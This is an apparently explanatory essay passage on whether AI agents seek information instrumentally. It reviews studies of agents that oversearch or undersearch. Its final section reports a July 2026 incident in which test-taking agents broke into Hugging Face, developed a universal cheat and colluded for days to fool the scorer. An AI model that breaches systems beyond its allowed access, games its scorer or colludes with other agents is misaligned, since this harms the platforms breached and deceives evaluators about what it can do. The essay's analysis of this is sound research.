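His reason was that the post treated reward functions as if they were an agent's goals. In practice, developers usually use reward to update a neural network during training, and the resulting agent needn't want reward or behave optimally. Turner added that his later work with Tadepalli was more realistic about this. Getting from rewards to goals still takes an extra step in that paper. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable agent may pursue goals of its own, and that different rewards in training would give it different goals.

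The distinction matters for information because training can reinforce searches that didn't help. If an agent makes ten searches and then answers correctly, a reward for the answer may strengthen the habit of making all ten, even if two would have been enough. The agent can then keep searching when searching has no value.

Thorstad describes a similar case of an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. An agent could come to collect information in the same way. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments, and notes that many known examples involve very simple systems. But experiments have found that language models also search needlessly.

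### Searching too much

Choi, Han and Lee (2026), in *JET*, studied agents that answer questions about large collections of computer code. The agents can search for text, open files and run read-only commands for up to 30 steps. To find out when an agent has enough information, the researchers made it answer after every step and had another language model score each answer. They took the earliest step with the highest score as the point where the agent should have stopped. On average, the scores levelled off while many agents were still searching.

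They then trained agents on examples that end at this point and include a short explanation of why the information is sufficient. For comparison, they also trained agents to imitate complete searches by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a test of 260 questions, with scores from 5 to 50, the results were as follows:

| Agent | Searches and other tool calls per question | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
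| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 18.1 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to stop on its own searches | 12.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to imitate the stronger model | 22.7 | 37.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B, before this training | 14.7 | 35.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B, trained to stop on its own searches | 12.9 | 34.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B, trained to imitate the stronger model | 23.7 | 35.1 |

After retraining, Qwen3-8B made a third fewer tool calls with almost no loss in score, so many of its original calls were unnecessary. The stopping points alone wouldn't show this, because the researchers identified them with hindsight, using reference answers that an agent doesn't have. An agent might sensibly have continued past such a point to make sure. But the retrained agent decided for itself when to stop and still scored about as well.

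Imitation increased searching in both models but improved only Qwen3-8B's score on this test. Ministral-3-8B often reached the step limit, and on 6 to 7% of questions it then failed to give a valid answer. In one case, a Qwen3-8B agent trained by imitation had read the relevant code within 11 tool calls but made 18 more, and scored 32. The agent that had learned to stop answered after 11 calls and scored 41. The models are small and Choi and colleagues trained each agent only once, but the experiment shows how training can pass on a habit of searching more than the task needs.

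Agents may also keep querying a source after deciding that it is useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tests several possible explanations. One is that agents think they aren't allowed to answer without evidence. When the prompt gave permission, one model answered too early, before seeing any real result, on 55% of the questions whose source would have recovered after three failures. Another is that agents don't realise their steps are limited. When the prompt stated a budget, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered at the deadline, whatever it was. Even an explicit rule for when to stop made their decision to stop depend only partly on the evidence.

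If an agent keeps searching when the next signal takes more resources to get than it is worth, the extra searches don't help it reach its goal. So they are poor evidence that it values information as a means to that goal.

### Searching too little

On other tasks, language models gather less information than they could use. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gives models a limited number of interactions with a task and compares the reward they reach with the maximum possible. Simple programs that explore first and then use what they find did significantly better than the models on every task and at every interaction limit. In one task, the agent looks for the highest point by querying one place at a time. Models often settled early on a local peak and used most of their remaining queries near it.

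In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), one player in a version of Battleship can either ask a partner about the hidden ships or take a shot. Many language models asked less informative questions and chose worse shots than the 42 human players.

The researchers measured a question by its expected information gain, the average number of bits by which the answer reduces uncertainty about the board. A yes/no question can gain at most 1 bit, and unreliable answers lower that limit, to about 0.53 bits if they are right 90% of the time. A method that helps the model choose informative questions raised the gain by up to 0.227 bits, to 94.2% of the achievable maximum. Similar methods raised accuracy in the game *Guess Who?* by 28 to 42 percentage points. The models could have gathered much more information, and they fell short both because they chose questions poorly and because they tended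 not to seek information.

The right amount of searching depends on the situation. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a check that reveals the answer reduces the reward by 0.2. An agent that is 70% sure should check, since it would then get 0.8 instead of an expected 0.7, while an agent that is 90% sure should answer immediately. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) contrasts this calculation with fixed routines. ChatGPT Deep Research, for example, always asked one round of clarifying questions before searching, and the coding agent SWE-agent started by reading through existing code. Stating the relevant probabilities helped a model weigh the trade-off and find the best action.

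None of the comparisons above varies the agent's goal while holding the environment fixed. They measure whether an agent searches too much or too little for its task, but don't show whether agents with different tasks would give up resources to get the same facts. A codebase would be a good place to test this, since researchers could make agents give up resources for each file and ask them different questions about the same code.

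### Learning how the scorer works

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret a single case. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, investigated with the research group Redwood Research and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours, then worked together for days to trick the scorer into accepting cheats.

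Many AI agents work on tasks where a scorer judges the result. An agent that wants a high score can benefit from knowing how the scorer works, whether the task is to write code, answer questions or find security flaws. This could be an example of instrumental convergence. The scoring rules would then be like the note about the clear corridor, which helped agents whichever safe they wanted to open.

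But the agents' interest could also have been specific to their task. They were trying to do well on one test, and the details of its scorer may be useless for anything else. If so, the scoring rules would be like the note with safe A's setting, which only agents that want safe A open have reason to buy.

Both explanations predict the same behaviour on this test. The large number of agents doesn't help distinguish the explanations, because the agents took the same test and communicated with one another. Training may also have reinforced attention to scorers directly, in which case the agents could have looked for the scoring rules out of habit.

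Changing the task while keeping the same scorer would help separate these explanations. Giving agents a goal that doesn't depend on the score would test whether they look for the scorer out of habit. Telling agents how the scorer works would remove their reason to look for it, but could also make cheating easier.
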